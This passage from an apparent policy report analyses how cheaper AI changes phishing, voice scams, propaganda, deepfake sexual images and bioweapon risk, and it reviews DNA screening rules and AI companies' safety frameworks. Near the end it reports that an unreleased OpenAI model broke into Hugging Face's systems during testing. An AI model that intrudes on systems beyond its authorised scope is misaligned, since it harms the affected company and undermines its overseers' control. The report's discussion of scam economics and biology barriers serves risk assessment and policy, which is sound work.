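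A scammer first needs the tool, which Heiding and colleagues estimate would take 260 hours to build, or $16,120 at an engineer's wage. At that cost, a scammer in a low-wage country would need to target about 10,200 people to break even. The estimates range from 2,900 to 54,000 because nobody knows how many clicks turn into payments. If a coding agent cut the building cost to a tenth, the middle estimate would fall to about 1,000 people. All of these estimates leave out the time needed to turn a click into money.

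### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test during a university's security training, with about 7,700 staff. Their system started with an email address, searched the web for its owner, and had small open-weight models summarise the person and write the message. People spent nearly 12 hours writing another 100 personalised emails by hand. The table adds wage costs, using the Russian and American hourly wages from the 2024 study.

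| | Same email to everyone | Personalised by AI | Personalised by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who clicked | about 4% | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Cost per email, Russian wage | almost nothing | $0.03 | $0.66 |
| Cost per email, American wage | almost nothing | $0.03 | $4.15 |
| Cost per click, Russian wage | almost nothing | $0.30 | $2.74 |
| Cost per click, American wage | almost nothing | $0.30 | $17.28 |

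The hand-written emails did best by a wide margin, even allowing for the small number sent. AI equalled the experts in the 2024 result, but that was a weaker comparison because those experts had written a single email for their whole group. The university staff were also warier than the students. They had received a warning a week earlier that an exercise was coming, which probably explains part of the drop from 54% to 10%.

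AI has therefore added a cheap middle option without removing the old trade-off. A gang with staff in a low-wage country can still do better by hand. Writing to all 3,310 people the AI system targeted would have taken one worker about ten weeks and cost $2,200 in wages, and a 24.2% click rate would have produced about 800 clicks instead of 330. Someone with $100 and no staff could not have done that, but could have paid for the AI version.

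### Phone calls and long cons

Voice scams are harder to scale because a human caller can deceive only one person at a time. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. Across five scams, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The figure was 36.1% for the most effective scam, which used a cloned voice posing as a sister in trouble. Including people who were unsure raises both figures, and nobody in the study faced a real call or lost money.

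The study attributes the main risk to "the economics of automation" rather than to any new power to persuade. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' own summary, reports that a human caller paid American wages loses about $27 an hour, while the three best-earning AI voices make $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, one line calling around the clock would take 226 to 655 days to repay the cost of building the system. A scammer with 100 lines would take two to seven days, if each line earned the same.

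The comparison with American wages makes human callers look less profitable than many of them are. If the researchers used the same $34.55 an hour as in their email study, the human caller brought in about $7.50 an hour, which would be a profit at Russian wages. Many phone scams already come from places with low wages. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts more than 80,000 complaints about call-centre fraud in 2025, with losses above $2.9 billion, and describes raids on call centres in India. With AI voices, criminals can make scam calls cheaply without a call centre.

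Some romance-baiting scams keep labour costs low by using forced workers. The workers befriend or court a stranger by text for weeks, then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Most were low-level workers, and many were victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did scripted chatting, while the other 13% ran the business and took the money.

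All 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI said that workers used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish or draft their messages. None reported that AI was running a whole scam. The main reason they gave was that trafficked workers still cost less than a model. Full automation would save these gangs money only if AI became cheaper than keeping a captive worker. Managers also reserve the final stage, when the victim pays, for their most skilled people.

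A small trial suggests that AI could do the chatting in scams. For a week, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, and believed both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten people installed it for the AI and four for the human. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers would probably have done better.

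### Propaganda and models that fit on a home computer

Most of these jobs do not need a strong model. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri, a researcher at RAND, measured how much computing a model would need to reproduce the material from real past campaigns. These included a fraud against a company of about 1,000 employees, a scam using cloned voices in live conversation, a network of political bots and a batch of 100,000 fake nude images. Nearly all could run on consumer hardware. Ten second-hand Nvidia V100s, an older type of chip, cost thousands of dollars in total and would provide more computing than even Puri's highest estimates, which include a tenfold safety margin.

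The model size needed to reach a given benchmark score also fell about tenfold in a year, across more than 5,000 open models. Puri's calculation assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the work, which Puri admits is not fully proven. The university trial partly supports this assumption for email, since its models had between three and 14 billion parameters and their messages still got more than twice the click rate of ordinary phishing. For politics, Puri cites an experiment in which a model with seven billion parameters was more persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models.

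Puri's bot network used 13,000 Twitter accounts to post about 65,000 messages over two weeks around Britain's Brexit referendum. At up to 100 tokens a message, the text comes to at most 6.5 million tokens, which would cost $260 at the list price of GPT-6.2 Astra or take one home graphics card about a day and a half at 50 tokens a second. A hired writer who needed two minutes per message would take nearly 2,200 hours and cost about $11,900 at the Russian wage. The saving would matter little to a government but might matter to a lone activist.

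Text was only part of the campaign's cost. It also needed 13,000 accounts, each of which posted only about five times. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the identities behind their fake profiles cost $70 to $100 each. At that price, 13,000 accounts would cost around $1 million. Crude bot accounts are presumably far cheaper, but someone still has to obtain them, keep the platform from deleting them and get people to read what they post. Accounts and attention are therefore more likely than writing to limit propaganda. Puri says the Brexit network is thought to have influenced the vote, but counting posts can't establish that anybody changed their mind.

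### Fake sexual images

Making a fake nude photograph of a real person once took editing skill and patience, or the money to hire someone who had them. In 2019 an app called DeepNude let users make one from a picture of the person clothed. According to Puri, people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week. The original code soon disappeared from the code-hosting site GitHub, but copies appeared elsewhere and clones are still in use. The model was small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Puri's scenario of 100,000 images in a month requires one image every 26 seconds.

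By early 2026 some people could make fake sexual images without downloading anything. The social network X included Grok, an AI tool that could generate images, and users could ask it to alter photographs that other people had posted. Grok then published the results on X, so a single request both made an image and distributed it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says that the tool did not effectively restrict explicit images and that people used it on a large scale to make them from ordinary photographs.

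In the decision rule, c has fallen to almost nothing, and for most people who make fake sexual images, V was never money. Someone who pays an editor $100 for a fake must value it at $100 or more. When making one takes a single typed sentence, a grudge, a dare or a moment's curiosity is enough. The new misusers are therefore people who would never have hired an editor or learned the skill, such as a former partner, a colleague or a pupil with a photograph of a classmate. Herley argued that most people escape ordinary cybercrime because attacking them would not be profitable. That does not protect them from someone who isn't after money, and anyone who has been photographed can be a victim.

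Some offenders do want money. In sextortion, they threaten to publish sexual images, real or fake, unless the victim pays. Falling costs help them as they help other scammers, because offenders who can make a fake no longer need to obtain a real picture.

For the casual misuser, only k remains, mainly the risk of shame or punishment. Both risks were probably small for someone using a tool on a mainstream social network, where thousands of others were doing the same.

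### What the official figures show

The cost studies predict a surge in cheap, tailored fraud, and companies that sell protection against fraud have reported one. SlashNext, whose figures Puri cites, counted 1,265% more phishing messages in September 2023 than in October 2022. This figure does not measure how many people lost money.

Official figures rose much more slowly. Complaints to the FBI's centre grew 17%, from 859,532 in 2024 to 1,008,597 in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, puts the 2015 number at 288,000, so complaints grew by an average of 13% a year over the decade. The latest increase was only a little above that average, and most of the decade's growth came before criminals had useful AI.

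In 2025 the FBI for the first time counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Total losses | Losses linked to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email fraud | $3 billion | over $30 million | 1% |
| Romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
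| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

The totals by type come from a brochure by IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. The AI figures come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* for investment fraud and from the security news site SecureWorld (2026) for the two rows below it.

These shares are almost certainly too low. Victims often cannot tell that a message came from a machine, and the FBI has said that its count may be too low. According to the interviews from the compounds, workers there used ChatGPT every day, yet the FBI linked only 7% of investment losses and 2% of romance losses to AI. But a scam in which a worker used AI to improve a translation might have succeeded without it, so the number of scams that involve AI is a poor measure of the number that AI caused.

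Total losses rose 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The reported losses that victims linked to AI could explain at most about a fifth of that rise, even if all of them were new that year. Losses involving cryptocurrency grew from $9.2 billion to $11.3 billion, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), and that growth equals about half of the total rise. The two categories overlap, because many AI-assisted scams end in a cryptocurrency payment. Cryptocurrency also lets thieves do without money mules.

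Losses in the AI cases averaged about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. If AI had mainly brought in amateurs running small scams, there would probably be many small losses. The high average seems to fit organised gangs using AI in long investment scams better, although people who lose a great deal may also be more likely to look into how it happened and report it.

These figures are of little use for measuring the harm from fake sexual images. The FBI's headline totals count money, so they miss cases where a pupil uses a fake image to humiliate a classmate and takes no money.

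### Acting on something other than the model

Restricting the models or the chips would do little to prevent these harms. Puri compared the scam and propaganda campaigns with everyday uses of AI and found that one biomedical experiment, which predicted the structures of 559 proteins, used enough computing to make hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A computing limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the experiment. Most other responses target payments, messages, criminals or the places where images appear.

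The FBI has the most data on payments. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, the bureau asks the banks involved to freeze the money. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take, or 58%. This works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the scam message. But the average case involved nearly $300,000, and the money frozen equalled about 3% of all reported losses. The method also depends on banks, and more than half of the losses involved cryptocurrency.

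Warnings can reach some of those victims. Through Operation Level Up, FBI agents contacted 3,780 people in 2025 who were being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of them did not know it. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, about $60,000 each, but this depends on a guess about how much more they would have paid.

Filters have a mixed record of catching phishing emails. The university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of the 3,949 sent in Czybik and colleagues' trial. AI may do better: in a 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 genuine ones. But 18 is too few to be sure about false alarms, because a filter that wrongly flagged one genuine email in ten would still flag none of 18 about 15% of the time. Czybik and colleagues would rather limit what a click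 can do, for example by requiring a second proof of identity so that a stolen password is not enough to log in.

Authenticating callers is harder. Phone companies can check whether a call really comes from the number it displays, which helps when a scammer pretends to use a number the victim knows. It helps less when a scammer imitates a daughter's voice and says she has lost her phone to explain the unfamiliar number. Rescorla mentions a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after a fake version of her daughter claimed to be in legal trouble.

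Arrests reach the people running large operations. American and Indian police made about 175 arrests in 13 joint operations in 2025, and one raid closed a call centre that victims blamed for $48.7 million in losses. Automation could weaken this kind of policing. A scam compound needs buildings, guards and dormitories that police can find. Gressel and colleagues point out that a gang using models instead of workers can spread out its operation and lose less in a raid.

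Laws on sexual images have mostly targeted publication. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed by the US Congress in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Mr. Deepfakes, a website devoted to fake sexual images, closed after press coverage and the passage of the act. Rescorla cites research by Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) indicating that total activity did not fall, because it moved to other sites.

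Large platforms can do more than the law requires. Apple and Google already keep pornographic apps out of their app stores, and people who want pornography mostly find it on the web instead. Rescorla expects a similar split for fake images, with strict rules on mainstream services and specialised services for everyone else. A service could block all nudity, but it has no general way to tell whether the person in a picture consented. Systems that search for illegal images of children mostly compare each picture with a database of known ones, so they miss newly made images.

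Users of Mr. Deepfakes moved elsewhere, but this is weak evidence against such rules because they had already sought out a specialised site once and could do so again. People who made a fake because the button was already on their screen may not go looking for another tool, and they are the misusers whom easier access brought in. Blocking the tool on a few large platforms would bring back a little of the effort that making a fake used to take, which may be enough to stop them.

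## Biology: where a cheap input may not be the one that matters

Anyone who can type a sentence can now make a fake image, but making a biological weapon takes a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill. Lowering the price of one input may therefore change very little. Still, DNA made to order and technical advice have both become much cheaper over the past few decades.

### The price of reading and writing DNA

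DNA stores genetic information as a string of chemical units called bases. Sequencing reads an existing string, and synthesis builds a new one from a written design. Carlson, a biotechnology analyst, began tracking the prices of both in 2000 and got many of the early figures by phoning people (Carlson, 2022). The table shows the figures converted to dollars per million bases.

| Price per million bases | 2003 | 2006 | 2009 | 2014 | Average fall per year |
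|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading DNA | $50,000 | $750 | $8 | $1.60 | 61% |
| Writing short strands | $150,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 | 8% |
| Writing whole genes | $4 million | $1 million | $390,000 | $150,000 | 26% |

The table stops in 2014 because Carlson's sequencing price for 2015 is exactly one-thousandth of the 2014 price, which is probably a typing error. Gene prices kept falling, to $20,000 per million bases in 2017.

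In 2003, writing a gene cost 80 times as much as reading one of the same length. By 2014 it cost about 94,000 times as much. One reason is that chemical synthesis adds bases one at a time, and some additions fail. *DNA storage*, a review of DNA as an archive for medical data, calculates that if 99% of additions work, about 30% of strands with 120 bases come out complete, but only 13% of strands with 200. Manufacturers therefore make short pieces and join them, which adds work.

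Limited demand also held synthesis back. Carlson notes that a company needs only one copy of a finished DNA design to make billions of products, whereas each better computer chip needs more transistors. Customers bought more DNA as it got cheaper, but the industry's total revenue barely grew over about ten years, and most companies that sold synthesis as a service have disappeared. Sequencing boomed over the same period and eliminated most of its labour. One recent machine reads more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs about an hour of hands-on work to start a run, according to Carlson's update *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025).

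Neither price follows a learning curve closely. Sequencing got 94 times cheaper between 2006 and 2009, then stayed at the same price from 2012 to 2014. Carlson's price table lacks the total output figures needed to test Wright's law properly, but the flat revenue allows a rough estimate. If customers spend the same amount every year, the price halves each time output doubles, a learning rate of 50%, compared with about 20% for solar panels. But low prices also raise sales, so this rate is weak evidence of how much manufacturers learned.

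Prices may also differ from costs. Carlson reports that synthesis companies often sold below cost, and warns that prices could rise when they stop or when competitors close. *DNA storage* cites a market report's price of about nine cents a base for gene synthesis, more than four times Carlson's figure for 2017. The two figures may cover different products, but a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong.

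Sequencing has fallen in price the fastest, and this probably helps defenders more than attackers, because doctors and health agencies use it to find out what is making people ill. A British hospital programme that sequences samples from patients with severe respiratory illness reaches a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report.

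### What stops people

The price of a 1,000-base gene fell from $4,000 in 2003 to $20 in 2017. One side of the dispute over biological risk expects such price falls, together with AI advice, to increase the number of dangerous actors. The British progress report shares this view, warning that new technology gives greater access, at low cost, to the skills and knowledge needed for high-risk research. People on this side can also point to a 2002 experiment in which scientists built a working virus from chemically synthesised DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes that experiment as the moment that showed synthesis could be used for harmful as well as useful ends. The experiment required experts, but the materials have since become far cheaper.

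The other side thinks that hands-on skill, equipment, materials and organisation still stop most people. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied past state weapons programmes for the book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argues that much of the necessary knowledge is never written down and passes between people who work side by side. Secrecy makes this worse because it separates people who need to learn from each other. On this view, skill is the limiting factor, so cheap DNA does little for people who lack it.

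Both sides cite the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, assets estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and several trained scientists. It repeatedly tried to make and release biological agents, but investigators have linked no deaths to those attempts. Its chemical weapons killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

Sceptics conclude that the sect did not lack money, and that its biologists would have made the same mistakes however far prices fell. But groups with plenty of money and too little know-how would also gain the most from good advice. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and found that accidents and failures had not deterred the leaders. The researchers compared tolerating such groups to playing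 Russian roulette, because most attempts fail but one may succeed.

The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, may have been the opposite case, an attack by someone with skill and very little money. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent them, though the suspect died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the sender already had the training, equipment and materials. Neither case shows what would happen if an outsider could get the training for free.

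### What happened when novices tried

A controlled trial can test part of this. Before 2026, published studies of AI help with hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that use a harmless stand-in to model the laboratory work of building a virus.

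The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters the companies use to block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
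| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimated effect on a typical task, from pooled results | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but with only nine successes in all, the true effect could be a large loss or a large gain. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner, although the gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The pooled estimate in the last row came from an analysis Hong and colleagues devised after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance. They interpret the estimate as a modest benefit, probably no more than 2.6-fold.

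The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell AI models, helped fund the trial. But the risk of bias looks small, because Hong and colleagues registered the design beforehand and the staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The trial supports the sceptics' view that the work is difficult. Almost everyone failed to finish the core tasks, even though the laboratory was free and already stocked. The trial's designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, while experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. But growing cells, which biologists usually learn from a mentor, proved easier than expected, and more than half of the novices with only the internet managed it. Some skills that look like barriers may be less rare than specialists assume.

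People with AI also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. AI could therefore bring in people who would otherwise have given up at the start, which would not show up in a count of finishers. Someone with more than eight weeks, or with partners, might turn the extra progress into success. A real attacker would also have to equip a laboratory and obtain materials, which the trial left out.

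### Why good answers do not become good laboratory work

AI helps novices much more with written and computer-based tasks than with lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 biology novices on such tasks from eight benchmarks, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. In the bench trial, AI models that outscore experts on tests of laboratory knowledge made little visible difference to who finished.

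Part of the gap comes from who asks the questions. Specialists write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In the bench trial, models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes on a task that required detailed design. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

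Some knowledge is also hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what a movement or a healthy sample looks like. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

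Arithmetic explains some of the rest. Unlike answering a written question, laboratory work requires a series of steps that must all succeed. If AI raises the chance of passing one step by a quarter, as it seemed to do for growing cells, and leaves the others unchanged, the chance of finishing all of them also rises by a quarter, from 6.6% to about 8.2%. In a group of 77, that is about one extra person. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

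These results apply to the models of mid-2025. The results of the RAND trial of cyberattack skills soon looked dated because newer software could carry out the work itself. Biology has no exact equivalent, since software cannot physically handle samples. Remotely operated robotic laboratories come closest, and the British progress report forecasts that biotechnology will shift towards them.

### When free advice changes the bill

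The share-of-cost calculation shows why people who agree on all this evidence can still disagree about AI. If AI is free, the new cost is (1 − s × f) times the old cost, where s is now the share of the old cost spent on expertise and f is the fraction of that expertise AI can replace.

| Share of cost spent on expertise (s) | Fraction AI can replace (f) | New cost as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|
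| 5% | All of it | 95% |
| 70% | A quarter | 82.5% |
| 70% | All of it | 30% |

If expertise is a small share of the total cost, making it cheaper saves little, as with the burglar's drill. Even when expertise is most of the cost, free advice saves little if AI replaces only an expert's explanations and the expensive part is their practical skill. The total cost falls sharply only if expertise is the main cost and AI can supply nearly all of it. Most of the argument is therefore about f, the share of expertise that AI can supply, and the bench trial suggests that f was low for novices using 2025 models.

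The Aum Shinrikyo case suggests a limit of this method: a secret group may be unable to hire the right expert at any wage, and then s has no meaningful value. The effect of AI then depends on whether its advice raises the chance of success. Taken at face value, the pooled estimate implies that AI multiplies that chance by 1.42, which cuts the cost per success by 30%. At the top of the interval the cut is 62%, and at the bottom AI raises the cost per success by 35%. Even the 62% cut is far smaller than the 200-fold fall in the price of a gene between 2003 and 2017.

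### Checking who orders DNA

If the price of DNA no longer keeps anyone out, governments can still control who buys it. In screening, a supplier checks the customer's identity and compares the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones before filling the order. DNA is a complementary input, one that a project needs alongside skill and equipment, so refusing to sell it can stop an attempt however good the AI advice is. With the pooled estimate of 1.42, screening would cancel the gain from AI if it blocked about 30% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. At the top of the interval, it would have to block about 62%.

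Screening began as a voluntary practice among private companies in the mid-2000s. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways for governments to extend it: voluntary guidance, conditions on public research money, and mandatory rules for everyone. Britain has adopted or proposed a version of the first, the United States the second, and the European Union the third.

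| | Policy in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | Nobody, though the guidance addresses all users and suppliers |
| United States | A condition of federal funding, in full force from October 2027 | Federally funded life scientists and the suppliers they buy from |
| European Union | Proposed rules in the Biotech Act | Nobody yet |

The American policy dates from 5 November 2026 and replaces a weaker framework from 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who buys from a supplier that doesn't meet these requirements can lose funding immediately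 and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy does not cover companies, individuals or laboratories that take no federal money.

Falling prices make that gap more serious. If checking an order costs a supplier $10, the check would have added 0.25% to the price of a 1,000-base gene in 2003 and 50% in 2017. As DNA gets cheaper, skipping the check saves a larger share of the price, and Carlson's account of companies selling below cost suggests that few could absorb the expense. This may be why major American manufacturers have endorsed a law that covers the whole market. Leaders of American DNA companies also signed an open letter for mandatory screening, alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and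 Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills are pending in both chambers of Congress. One of them, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

The British government said in July 2026 that it would decide within a year whether to turn its guidance into law. In August ministers were considering an amendment to existing legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European proposal for screening and reporting duties is part of a much larger bill on the biotechnology industry. In June 2026 EU ministers disagreed over an unrelated part of that bill, how long drug companies should keep their monopolies, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits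 EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026).

Buyers can order DNA from abroad, so one country's rules have limited reach. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would adopt screening to keep their American customers. That depends on the rules covering enough of the American market to make screening worthwhile for those suppliers.

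Screening also covers only one input, synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that not all pathogen work starts with it, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whatever the cause of an outbreak. Her comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the American policy.

### Machines that print DNA

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so there is no outside supplier to check the order. Universities have good reasons to want one, such as not having to wait for a delivery. The American policy addresses the missing check by requiring new synthesisers to refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. The European proposal also covers benchtop equipment.

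DJI tried something similar when it made drone owners log in, and a good programmer could probably have removed that restriction. A synthesiser may be easier to protect, since manufacturers sell far fewer of them and know most of their customers. Older machines are a harder problem. According to Gronvall, the American policy applies only to new machines, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs.

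How quickly this problem grows depends on how soon such machines become cheap and easy to use. Carlson's price series does not show when that will happen, because it tracks what suppliers charge for finished DNA, and its figures for the output of commercial synthesis machines end in 2008.

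## How risk assessments can record price beside capability

AI companies could keep a fuller record of prices than Carlson has for DNA, because they set many of the prices themselves. They already publish documents with criteria for when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In most of these documents, the companies define danger by what a model can do. They occasionally mention money, usually in a single clause.

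### What triggers action today

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI system that is meant to trigger safeguards or review once reached. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect in July, has four. One concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and describes the user by education, as someone with a basic technical background such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns new kinds of weapon, and depends on whether AI could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives the example of a team with "millions of dollars available" and recent PhDs from top programmes. The other two cover the automation of AI research and AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

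The research threshold is the only one that a price cut alone could trigger. One way to meet it is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what those people cost. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year and a model could do the same work for $20 million. The model would not meet the threshold, but it would if its price fell to $5 million, even with no new capability. Researchers have measured the cost of benchmark runs falling by a factor of five to ten a year, and at that rate the drop would take seven to ten months.

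Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly released models, including old ones, so it has a regular chance to notice when something has become cheap. Between reports, it promises extra analysis for a public release only when the new model is significantly more capable, not when it is just cheaper. If it justifies a decision partly by the risk that other companies' models already pose, it has to compare their capabilities and safeguards with its own, but not their prices.

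OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) considers cost earlier, when the company decides which kinds of risk to track. One of the five tests is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not have been caused at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with the tools of 2021 or so. A large enough fall in cost can therefore put a risk on the list. The thresholds for risks already on the list mostly leave cost out. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, regardless of what each exploit costs.

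OpenAI's framework applies to new and updated deployments. Its examples of changes that call for a new assessment include releasing a model's weights and letting customers fine-tune it, but not cutting its price. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if another lab had already released a similar one, though this comparison is also about capability rather than price.

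In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the existing Critical definition. Astra is also more token-efficient, but that definition does not include token efficiency.

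The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Its biological and chemical level refers to help for actors with low to medium resources. The cyber level in the previous version, from February 2025, was the closest any of these companies came to a price threshold. It applied to models that could cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. The September version replaced this with a general test of additional expected harm at severe scale. However, Google kept cost in its threshold for automating the work of its own AI researchers, which requires a model to do that work at roughly comparable cost.

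Anthropic and Google both count cost when AI replaces their own staff, but mostly leave it out when AI helps an attacker. This is probably because a company knows its own payroll but has to guess an attacker's budget.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It addresses falling costs only indirectly. Its definitions of biological and cyber risk include lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, and it lists the number, capacity and motivation of those actors among the factors that affect risk. Companies may schedule evaluations by time or by the amount of computing a model uses when it runs. They must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip the update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions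 of use have not changed. That exemption could cover an old model now sold at a tenth of its former price.

| Text | Main trigger | Where money or attacker resources appear | Review after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | What a model lets a described user do | "Millions of dollars" for teams making novel weapons; cost within a factor of five for AI research | Every three to six months, all public models |
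| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | High and Critical capability | Cost is part of the test for which risks to track | When a deployment changes significantly |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Critical capability levels | Actors with low to medium resources; comparable cost for AI research | Regular tests of the strongest models |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Risk tiers that each company defines, mainly by capability | Barriers to entry; number and capacity of malicious actors | Every six months for the strongest models, unless nothing has changed |
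| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10^25 training operations | None in the trigger | Continuing duties for models above the line |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | More than 10^26 training operations | The developer's revenue, for the heavier duties | Before a new or substantially modified model |

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, company frameworks like these served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. If companies leave price out of their frameworks, lawmakers who borrow from those frameworks are likely to leave it out too.

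### What a training-compute trigger misses

The laws in the last two rows of the table start from the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Regulators like this measure for good reasons. A developer knows the number before training begins, outsiders can roughly check it against the chips used, and it takes almost no work to calculate. It works fairly well for picking out the first model to reach a new level of ability.

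A fixed threshold for training compute works badly for models that reach a capability level after the first model does, because the models just under the threshold get stronger every year. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. If the computing needed to match it falls threefold a year, the rate researchers estimated for 2012 to 2023, a developer could reproduce it below the threshold after about two years and a month. At the faster rates the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found for 2023 to 2025, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, it would take seven to ten months.

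The measure also does not count the tokens a user pays for after training, although AISI's tests suggest that the token budget can determine whether an attack succeeds. A model that was above the threshold at release stays above it, so the trigger is not activated again when the developer cuts the price by 80%.

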